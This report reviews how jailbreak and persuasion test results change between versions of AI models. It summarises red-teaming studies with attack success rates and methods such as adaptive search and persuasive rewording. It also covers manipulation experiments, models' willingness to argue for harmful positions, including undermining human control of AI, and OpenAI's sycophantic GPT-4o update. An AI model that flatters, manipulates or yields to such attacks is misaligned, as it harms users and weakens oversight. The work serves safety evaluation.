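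Even an honest developer can misjudge whether a change is material if it relies on the wrong evidence. General benchmarks measure a model's capability but not its willingness, as the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash show. Google DeepMind found no material gain in capability over version 3.7, but the score on its automated multilingual safety test, where lower is better, rose by 5.4 percentage points. Google called this a slight regression, and its staff found that the flagged answers were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. They were probably right not to be alarmed, but a developer that had looked only at coding and reasoning scores would have missed the shift, which appeared in a test of behaviour.

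Persuasion is even further from what benchmarks measure. Google DeepMind (2026) found that a model's success at manipulating people in one subject did not predict its success in another. If results about investments don't predict results about health, a mathematics score is unlikely to predict either. A model's willingness to persuade can also change separately from its ability. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that newer GPT and Claude models had become less willing to attempt such persuasion, while Gemini had become more willing.

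Google could leave refusals out of the comparison for Gemini 3 Pro because it had judged the model not capable enough to help with a severe attack. That reason does not apply to Gemini 4 Argon. In the summary that Zvi quotes, Google could not rule out that the model without safeguards was approaching critical levels in hacking and biology, so its case for releasing Argon depends partly on refusals and filters. If an update weakened them but left every capability score the same, the risk would rise, but the two conditions for a new full assessment would not be met.

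## How much red-teaming results change between versions

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with the same harmful requests: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the point release Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded about three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, a change that capability scores would probably not have revealed.

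### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The study by Nicola Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, hacking and child safety. A language model that does not refuse harmful requests wrote the attacks, with no human attackers involved, and an automatic scorer picked out the apparent successes. Five AI judges, each from a different company, then read those replies, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful.

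All three models faced two kinds of attack on every request. In adaptive search, the attacking model revised its attempts in light of the target's replies. In persuasive rewording, it had one try at putting the request more convincingly and got no feedback. Each model therefore faced 15,652 attempts. (Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also faced two other kinds of attack, but Fable 5.1 did not, so the comparison leaves them out.)

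| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive search, if the model replied | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasive rewording, if the model replied | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

At Fable 5's success rate, about 426 attempts against Fable 5.1 would have succeeded, but 1,282 did. With this many attempts, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

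About two thirds of the increase came from persuasive rewording, which succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1. Adaptive search also did better against Fable 5.1, but partly because that model answered more often. Fable 5 returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful, to 44% of all attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search had similar success rates against the two models, while persuasive rewording still succeeded almost 14 times as often against Fable 5.1.

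Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent strength against adaptive search came from declining to answer. That matters for understanding the model, but attacks still failed when it declined to answer.

The weak areas also changed between versions. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and on writing software exploits (21.9%), where both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5's main weakness was misinformation, at 21.7%. Fable 5.1's was psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, followed by white-collar crime, at 31.7%. A red team that used the Opus 4.8 results to plan its tests of Fable 5.1 would have assigned its hacking specialists to the category that had improved most.

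On child-safety requests, the success rate of adaptive search fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Successes by persuasive rewording rose from 1 to 34, so the combined success rate stayed at about 5%.

Franco concludes that every version needs its own assessment, broken down by type of harm, and that reusing the previous version's assessment for a point release is "not safe practice".

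### How far to trust the comparison

The most serious problem is that Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which was tested some months after the other two. A better attacker may therefore account for part of the increase. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain.

One of Franco's arguments for the direction is that a better attacker should have raised the success rate of both kinds of attack about equally. This isn't very convincing, because a newer model might be much better at writing a single persuasive request, while adaptive search gives a weaker attacker more chances to make up for poor first attempts. Franco also writes that the adaptive-search gap is "exactly zero" among attempts that got a reply, but the study's table has 9.74% and 12.07%.

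It is harder to explain why a better attacker would have done worse on child safety under adaptive search. But the conditions differed there too, because a different scorer chose which replies the judges saw.

The institute could settle much of this with little effort by sending Fable 5 the persuasive rewordings written for Fable 5.1. They don't depend on the target's replies, so they can be reused unchanged. Franco acknowledges that nobody has rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

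The judges are a smaller concern, because Fable 5 had the lowest rate of harmful replies of the three models whether Franco required one judge or all five to call a reply harmful. As the requirement rose, the ratio of Fable 5.1's rate to Fable 5's grew from 2.2 to 5. The ranking of the other two models is less certain, since Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough.

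The study also comes from a single institute, which used its own attack software and did not have people check the judgements on a large scale. Human experts might have found different weaknesses. Because Franco compared released models, the results don't show how much a model changes between a snapshot from the last month of training and the final version.

The study is good evidence against assuming that a point release is at least as hard to attack as its predecessor, but it is too weak to establish that Fable 5.1 is three times easier to attack.

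### Replaying old attacks on new generations

Franco's study generated new attacks for each model. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, did the same, but also tried the attacks developed against one model on other models. Mitra tested four generations of Gemma, a family of open models from Google, and ran an automated search three times against each generation. Each run developed a varied collection of attacks. An AI judge counted an attack as successful only if the model did not refuse and its reply was harmful.

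Attacks developed against each generation of Gemma succeeded on that generation at average rates of 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. When Mitra replayed each collection of attacks on the other generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. The attacks developed against Gemma 3 had a 2.4% success rate on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of those that had worked on Gemma 3 can have worked on its successor.

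These replay rates are much lower than those in the first version of the paper, which counted any reply other than a refusal as a success. By that measure, 14% to 18% of replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 4, and 44% to 52% on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3. Old attacks often still got an answer, but usually a harmless one. A developer that replays old attacks can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on what it counts as a success.

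Three runs per model are too few to establish that Gemma 3 was worse than Gemma 2. Every Gemma 3 run had a higher rate than every Gemma 2 run, but 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three put the three highest together, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.10. Mitra has withdrawn the claims of statistical significance made in the paper's first version. The judge is another weak point, since a larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 "harmful" verdicts that Mitra checked.

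The Gemma results probably understate how many attacks would survive an ordinary update. The four generations range from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, and Google added image input with Gemma 3. Two snapshots of one model from its last month of training should be much more alike.

Some evidence suggests steadier progress. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 GPT and Llama models and concludes that advances in safety training have made newer models in the same family less vulnerable. But the attack methods were published ones, so developers may have trained newer models to resist them.

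### Versions that share a training run

A more controlled experiment shows how much red-teaming results can change even when the developer changes almost nothing. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. Some pairs of models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their post-training examples. Others came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The team collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

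A prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one model also did so on another model from the same pretraining run in 75% of cases, and on a model from a new pretraining run in 61%. The strict cut-off exaggerates the loss. On average, the most effective tenth of prompts for one model worked 99% as often on a model from the same run and 93% as often on a model from a new run.

The ranking of attacks was less stable. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most successful against both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, even if the data are the same.

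This result is encouraging for replaying known attacks on a later snapshot, since the final version normally comes from the same pretraining run. But real updates usually change the training examples as well as their order, so fewer attacks should still work than in this experiment. The models also had at most 1 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and nobody has repeated the experiment at frontier scale.

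Two snapshots can also look equally safe and then respond differently to the same further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of one pretraining run, one ending with safety-related text and the other with ordinary web text. After an initial round of post-training, both refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then gave both the same training on preferred answers, and the branch that had ended with safety text kept more of its refusals. Matching scores are therefore weak evidence that two snapshots will respond alike to later post-training.

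In *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues report that a team from Amazon and the testing company Chatterbox Labs ran automated attacks on each snapshot of Nova 2, a commercial model family, during development. The model became better at coding, but attacks succeeded slightly more often on a later snapshot than on an intermediate one. The two latest snapshots had similar average attack success rates, but different kinds of attack worked on them.

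Dupuy and colleagues also found that adding more safety data didn't steadily improve the model's defences, partly because Amazon was trying to reduce refusals of harmless requests at the same time. A developer that tries to reduce such refusals late in training could easily undo part of an earlier safety gain.

The Nova results best match the situation of a developer deciding whether to carry over a test from an earlier snapshot. But the text gives no attack success rates, so a "slightly lower" rate could be due to chance. The authors work for the model's developer and the vendor of the testing software. They also had to update their AI judge as the model's answers changed, and unless they rescored the older snapshots, the judge could account for some of the apparent change. Still, the two latest versions show why a similar average doesn't make two snapshots equivalent.

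### Human attackers

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had human red-teamers develop new attacks on successive versions of one model under equal conditions. The closest study, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), reused a fixed set of prompts instead. Twenty-six professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images. The researchers tried these on four models and later on their successors, and people rated how harmful the replies were.

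| Older and newer model | Older model's attack success rate | Newer model's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

Here too, the totals combine changes in opposite directions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the success rate rose from 9% to 27% for prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% for text prompts. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than the older ones.

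These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which would make the increases larger. The number of raters fell from 17 to 12 between the two rounds, so some of the difference may be due to the change in raters. Because the prompts were fixed, the study can't show what the red-teamers would have found by adapting their attacks to the newer models.

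People devise new attacks in public contests, but they test them on models that are available at the same time. In a contest in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar weaknesses, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Attacks saved from the contest also worked on two models that were not included in it. This is good evidence that related versions can share failures, but it is little help in identifying failures that only the newer version has.

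In a later contest, 464 participants attacked 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could switch between models and adapt an attack that had worked on one for use on another, which may have made the models' weaknesses look more alike. The organisers hope to repeat the contest every quarter with the latest models and new scenarios. New scenarios will keep the test from becoming outdated, but a change in the success rate against a developer's models could then come from the scenarios instead of the models. Keeping a few old scenarios in each round would help separate the two effects.

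In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, expert attackers took 10 minutes to find an attack that worked across many biological requests on one system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a change "between model generations". But AISI doesn't name the systems or say that they came from the same developer, so they may not be two versions of the same model.

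In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says the team already knew the quicker attack from public sources. The other system, which took seven hours, required a new attack. It was much harder to break, but a test that tried only known attacks might have wrongly found it secure. AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested.

### Known failures and clean results

Red-teaming an earlier version can give a developer a list of attacks that worked, or a report that serious attempts failed. The list remains useful after an update because many of the attacks may still work, especially if the new version comes from the same pretraining run. The developer can retry them to find out, and until then it is sensible to assume they still work.

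One failed replay doesn't prove that the developer has fixed a weakness. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten replies to each jailbreak prompt and found that, for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single replay will fail 70% of the time, but ten replays will all fail only about 3% of the time. Even if all ten fail, a slightly different attack might succeed.

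A finding of no successful attacks is much less likely to hold for the next version. In three of Franco's ten categories, persuasive rewording never succeeded against Fable 5 but did succeed against Fable 5.1. In one of these, intellectual property, it failed on all of about 300 requests against Fable 5 but succeeded 16 times against Fable 5.1. The change of attacker may explain some of these successes, but Ford and colleagues found much the same with identical prompts. The success rate against Claude rose from 9% to 19%, so at least a tenth of the attacks must have failed on the older model and succeeded on the newer one.

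Replaying the old list of attacks can't show whether the new version has become vulnerable in areas where the earlier version held up, because the list contains no attacks from those areas. Testers have to search those areas again, and the number of attempts they need depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect.

A clean red-teaming result is easier to defend for a new version if it came from a safeguard the developer hasn't changed. If a filter blocked every dangerous request before the model could answer, retraining the model may make little difference to the outcome of those requests. Retraining could still affect the outcome of new requests, since AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack when its developer hasn't improved the defences to match.

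## How much persuasion results change between versions

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same experiment. The 6 August 2024 version moved participants' opinions by 8.62 percentage points, and the 27 March 2025 version moved them by 11.76. Outside estimates put both versions at the same scale, so the increase probably came from post-training.

These figures are from the study's preprint. *Science* published the study in December 2025, according to *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025).

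### The two versions of GPT-4o

The comparison comes from the last of the study's three experiments, which had 19,812 participants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an issue, a model and one of eight sets of instructions for the model, such as to present facts and evidence, tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The two versions therefore argued about the same range of issues, with the same instructions and with similar people, so the different results are most likely due to the models themselves.

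Subtracting one GPT-4o version's effect from the other's gives 3.14 points, but the researchers' direct comparison found a difference of 3.50 points, about 40% of the older version's effect. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. The experiment was precise enough to distinguish the newer GPT-4o from GPT-4.5, which moved opinions by 10.51 points.

The newer version's share of accurate claims, as rated by a fact-checking model, was also 12.53 percentage points lower. The false claims probably don't explain why it was more persuasive, because telling a Llama model to use made-up information slightly lowered its accuracy but didn't make it more persuasive.

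The number of claims is a more likely explanation. When told to rely on evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Its advantage over the older version was also largest under the evidence instructions.

Testing both versions in one experiment mattered because the same model's accuracy could differ between experiments. GPT-4.5 was tested in two of the three experiments, and under the evidence instructions 56% of its claims were accurate in one and 72% in the other. If those figures had come from two versions of a model tested in separate experiments, a reader would probably have concluded that the model had improved.

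### Post-training and scale

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much persuasiveness depends on scale, measured by the computing power used in pretraining. The largest model used more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest. The researchers gave some of the models identical post-training so that it could not explain differences between them.

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among models with identical post-training, the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). Scale therefore did not reliably predict how persuasive those models were.

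At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, matching the 3.50-point difference between the GPT-4o versions would take

10^(3.50 / 1.59) ≈ 160

times more computing power. Nobody should take this as a forecast, since it extends the trend far beyond the models tested, but it shows how large the change was by the standard of scale. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that scale helped less and less when people read one message instead of holding a conversation.

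The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. One method used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. This added 2.32 points on average to two Llama models. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.63 points on average to the commercial models. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no reliable effect. A developer therefore can't predict the change in persuasiveness from the amount of extra training, because one method can add several points and another almost nothing.

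This undermines a common reason for carrying results over, which is that the base model has stayed the same. OpenAI also gave this reason for o1. Persuasion depends heavily on how a model uses its knowledge, and post-training changes that. A developer that checked only whether the underlying model had changed would have treated the two GPT-4o versions as equivalent. Even a developer that allowed for the gain predicted from ten times more computing power would have expected less than half the actual gain.

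Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) reported that each new generation of Claude wrote more persuasive arguments than the one before. But successive generations differ in both pretraining and post-training, so that result can't separate the effects of the two. The GPT-4o comparison comes much closer to doing so.

### Months of training and weeks of training

The two GPT-4o versions were more than seven months apart, whereas a developer deciding whether to repeat a study before release usually has a snapshot that is a few days or weeks old. If the 3.50-point gain had built up evenly, it would have been about 0.1 points a week, which no ordinary persuasion study could detect. But post-training doesn't work evenly, so OpenAI might have added most of the gain in one update, and the study can't show when the gain occurred.

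OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either version, so the comparison also relies on an estimate for both from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI development. If the newer version in fact had more pretraining, post-training would explain less of the difference between them.

The result also covers only one pair of versions. Another update might leave persuasiveness unchanged or reduce it, especially if the developer were trying to make its model more balanced. The result is good evidence that persuasiveness can change a lot without an increase in model size, but it can't establish how often that happens.

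Testing persuasion on a series of snapshots from the last weeks of training would answer the question more directly. Google did something close to this when it tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, but it published figures only for the final version.

### Google's comparison of two Gemini models

The main evidence on the other side is Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 610 British participants, 421 talked with a model that was told to persuade them of a set position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against that position. Google recorded how much participants' opinions changed and whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

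Both models influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The results did not come near Google's alert threshold for harmful manipulation.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI disputes what the comparison shows, pointing out that the average odds of a change in belief (the chance of a change divided by the chance of no change) roughly doubled between the two models. The margins of error were so wide that even a doubling was not statistically significant. FAR.AI concludes that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more effective at persuasion as well as more willing to attempt it, but accepts that the data can't establish this with much confidence.

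The objection about sample size is strong, because Google's study could easily have missed a change as large as the one between the GPT-4o versions. Suppose that the 421 people were split evenly between the two models and that 40% of those who talked with Gemini 2.5 Pro ended up on its side of the scale. If Gemini 3 Pro moved average opinion 3.5 points further, as the newer GPT-4o did, and opinions had a standard deviation of 30 points, about 45% would end up on its side. With roughly 210 people per model, the margin of error on that 5-point difference would be about 9 percentage points either way.

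FAR.AI's conclusion is still only a best guess. Wide margins leave room for a large increase, but they also leave room for none.

The study was better suited to Google's own purpose, because even a small study can show that a model's effect is far below a danger threshold. The results support the claim that Gemini 3 Pro was not dangerously manipulative under these conditions, but not the stronger claim that it was no more persuasive than its predecessor. A developer would need support for that stronger claim to reuse the older model's result as a measurement.

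### Differences between subjects and countries

Akbulut and colleagues later tested Gemini 3 Pro on a much larger scale, with 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. They didn't compare it with another version, but their results show that comparing versions in one setting reveals little about how they compare in others.

In the policy task, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaigning organisation. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two food supplements and could spend their bonus on a trial. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious.

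On policy, the model did better than the information cards on three of the four measures, and explicitly instructing it to manipulate made no significant difference. On finance, those instructions made the model better at strengthening people's existing preferences. On health, the model without the instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference, and only the model with them was significantly better than the cards at reversing one. A new version could therefore be more persuasive about health even if it were no more persuasive about policy.

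Results also differed between countries on every measure in every subject. Nearly all comparisons between India and the other two countries showed a significant difference, while most between Britain and the United States did not. However, these tests combined all participants in each country, including those who had only read the cards. They are evidence that people in India responded differently to the tasks, but not that the model had a larger or smaller effect there.

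Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro only in Britain, using donations and petitions like those in the policy task. A developer that wants to carry over a "no change" result has good reason to limit it to similar topics and people.

### Willingness to persuade

FAR.AI instead measured how often models agree to argue for a position when asked. In its test, a model is told to persuade a person of some statement and given a message with that person's own view. The test then checks whether the model's reply tries to persuade them. The statements range from trivial opinions to support for terrorism and other serious crimes. No one can ethically test whether arguments for such crimes persuade real people, so the test measures only attempts.

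In February 2026, FAR.AI reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted almost every request on clearly harmful subjects, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 35%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both stayed below 10%. They also refused 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control over AI, which earlier models had almost never refused.

The rates also fluctuated widely between successive releases of Gemini Pro, with no overall trend towards refusal. Gemini 3 Flash attempted fewer harmful requests than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, but in the earlier 2-series the Flash models were less cautious than the Pro models. Results from a model's predecessor or from the larger model in its series did not reliably predict its behaviour.

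The reasoning setting mattered as much as the change of version. With reasoning set to low, Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90% of the harmful requests, far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. With reasoning set to high, it attempted about 25%, somewhat fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wording had a smaller effect. After FAR.AI removed two sentences from the instructions, one of which described the exercise as research, the model still attempted 75% of the requests. A developer that reports one attempt rate for a version needs to report the settings too.

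Google's finding on effectiveness and FAR.AI's on willingness can both be right, because these traits can change separately. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests of each model, and 2% of attempts succeed with either one. If the older model attempts 35% of the requests and the newer one attempts 95%, they persuade 7 and 19 people respectively. The newer model would do nearly three times as much harm without being any better at persuasion. Google's experiment could not have revealed this, because it measured success on subjects that a model will normally argue about when told to.

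Google DeepMind found that versions of Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when only supposed to help someone reach a decision. Google saw no evidence that this made the model more effective.

The larger study suggests that Google was right not to treat the tactics as a measure of success. On policy questions, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies when it was explicitly told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't, but the two groups of participants changed their minds at rates that did not differ significantly. More manipulative language may still be a reason to change a model, because manipulating people shows less respect for their judgement even when it doesn't work.

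### Newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments run about three months apart, with 19,145 participants in all. The second experiment used newer models from three of the four developers and the same model, Grok 4, from xAI. In both experiments, the chatbots argued about immigration and the American minimum wage.

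In the August 2025 experiment the chatbots took one fixed side of each issue, whereas in November they argued against whatever the participant believed, so subtracting one month's effect from the other's is misleading. But Grok 4 can serve as a baseline for both months, provided xAI did not change it in between. The table shows the minimum-wage results as the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

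| Developer | August 2025 | Lead over Grok 4 | November 2025 | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 | 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 | 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 | 1.4 | Gemini 3: 13.6 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 | −1.0 | GPT-5: 14.5 | 3.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 | – | Grok 4: 10.7 | – |

Gemini's measured effect fell slightly between versions, but all three newer models did better relative to Grok 4 than their predecessors had. The margin of error on each change in the lead over Grok 4 is about 5 points, and only OpenAI's gain of 4.8 points comes close to exceeding it. All three comparisons also use the same Grok 4 results, so an unusually low figure for Grok in November would have enlarged every lead. The newer models may well be more persuasive, but these results are not enough to confirm it.

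Chen and colleagues put more weight on the ranking, which was fairly stable. Claude came first in both experiments, GPT and Gemini were usually in the middle, and Grok was generally last. This gives some support for applying a rough ranking of developers to new versions, but doing so would have failed for GPT-4o. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the older version of GPT-4o was slightly less persuasive than Grok-3, whose effect was 9.05 points, while the newer version was the most persuasive model in the experiment.

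The best instructions also changed from model to model. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, telling a model to rely on facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. In Chen and colleagues' August test, the same instructions reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. In November, similar instructions appeared to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A developer that repeated its old study on GPT-5 with the instructions that had worked best on GPT-4o would have measured only about half the effect GPT-5 could produce. Reusing the old instructions makes the comparison between versions fair, but finding the new version's full ability also requires trying others.

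What makes models persuasive may also change between versions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more checkable claims were associated with more persuasion. In the November conversations, Chen and colleagues found almost no association between attitude change and citing sources and numbers. Attitude change was most strongly associated with urging people to act, such as by contacting a politician. These are correlations, and a chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person already seems to agree. But they are a reason not to assume that the explanation for one generation's persuasiveness will hold for the next.

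*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study led by Hackenburg, also compared newer systems with skilled people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts could choose their issues, prepare in advance, practise for hours and compete for £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was about three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

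The study doesn't measure how persuasiveness changes between versions, but its results mean that developers can no longer safely assume leading models are less persuasive than a good human campaigner in written conversation. They therefore can't rely on that assumption to dismiss small gains between versions. The assumption may still hold for speech or in-person meetings, which the experiments did not cover.

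### Changes in the audience

Persuasion results can also change when the model stays the same. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. The model corrected some of these beliefs, but its effect was 28% smaller among people who had first read a short message saying it was biased against their party.

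A political row about a chatbot could have a similar effect between one study and the next. If the newer GPT-4o's effect of 11.76 points fell by 28%, the drop would be about 3.3 points, nearly as much as the difference between the two versions. A developer that tested one version in spring and its successor in autumn might conclude that post-training had made the model less persuasive, when the public had become more suspicious of it.

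Researchers can compare two versions fairly by testing both in the same weeks and assigning participants to them at random, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This requires the old version to still be available, and FAR.AI found that Google had already withdrawn some of the Gemini 2.5 releases. Once a company withdraws a version, outside researchers can test it only if the company keeps a copy and is willing to share it.

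## Whether a short re-test can show that a full study is needed

A short re-test can fail by missing a real change or by prompting a full study that isn't needed. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o with several of the checks that such a re-test might use, released it, and had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI ran stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Staff experts talked with the model in "vibe checks". Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of customers tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

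The stored tests generally looked good, and the customers seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though some of them were bothered by its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' doubts and completed the release on 25 April.

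The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had seen the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting this fault. The company had already admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

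After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments within a week of the withdrawal, so they are evidence of its intentions but not of whether it carried them out.

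The case gives some support to human testing, because people noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers. But nobody had said what the fault was, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have similar misgivings about updates that turn out to be fine. If they have them about every second update, a rule that any misgiving triggers a full study would save very little work.

### General capability scores

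Scores in mathematics and coding have no obvious connection with flattery, but they are more closely related to some kinds of persuasion. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. More capable models ranked higher on most of the tests of rational persuasion (open argument from reasons and evidence). Two of the three manipulation tests that the researchers considered reliable did not show this pattern.

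A large rise in capability is therefore a fair reason to suspect that a new version argues better, and to repeat the study. An unchanged capability score is much weaker evidence that persuasiveness hasn't changed. The two GPT-4o versions differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness even though they were probably the same size, and capability scores don't measure willingness.

### Stored prompts and automated attackers

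Replaying old red-team prompts is the cheapest check on willingness, but it misses any attack that isn't in the collection. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows how much a collection of well-known tricks can miss. Franco tried six fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, in about 47,000 attempts each on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The disguises succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while adaptive search on the same underlying requests succeeded 8.52% and 5.02% of the time. A developer that had used only the fixed disguises would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable both models were.

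Automated attackers remove part of this blind spot, and even a short run can find many of the attacks that work. About half of the adaptive search's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step. Longer runs can still be expensive, and Franco gave up one type of attack on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

An automated attacker can also miss attacks that its model wouldn't generate. Franco's study can't show how much human testers would have added, but it may be quite a lot, since AISI experts needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break one system.

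### AI judges

A person or an AI model must then decide which replies are harmful. Franco's five AI judges rated the same 6,840 replies, and the share they labelled harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. If a developer switched from the lowest-scoring judge to the highest-scoring one between two versions, the measured rate could more than triple without any change in the model. The developer should therefore use the same judge for both versions, or rescore the old replies with the new judge if it has to change.

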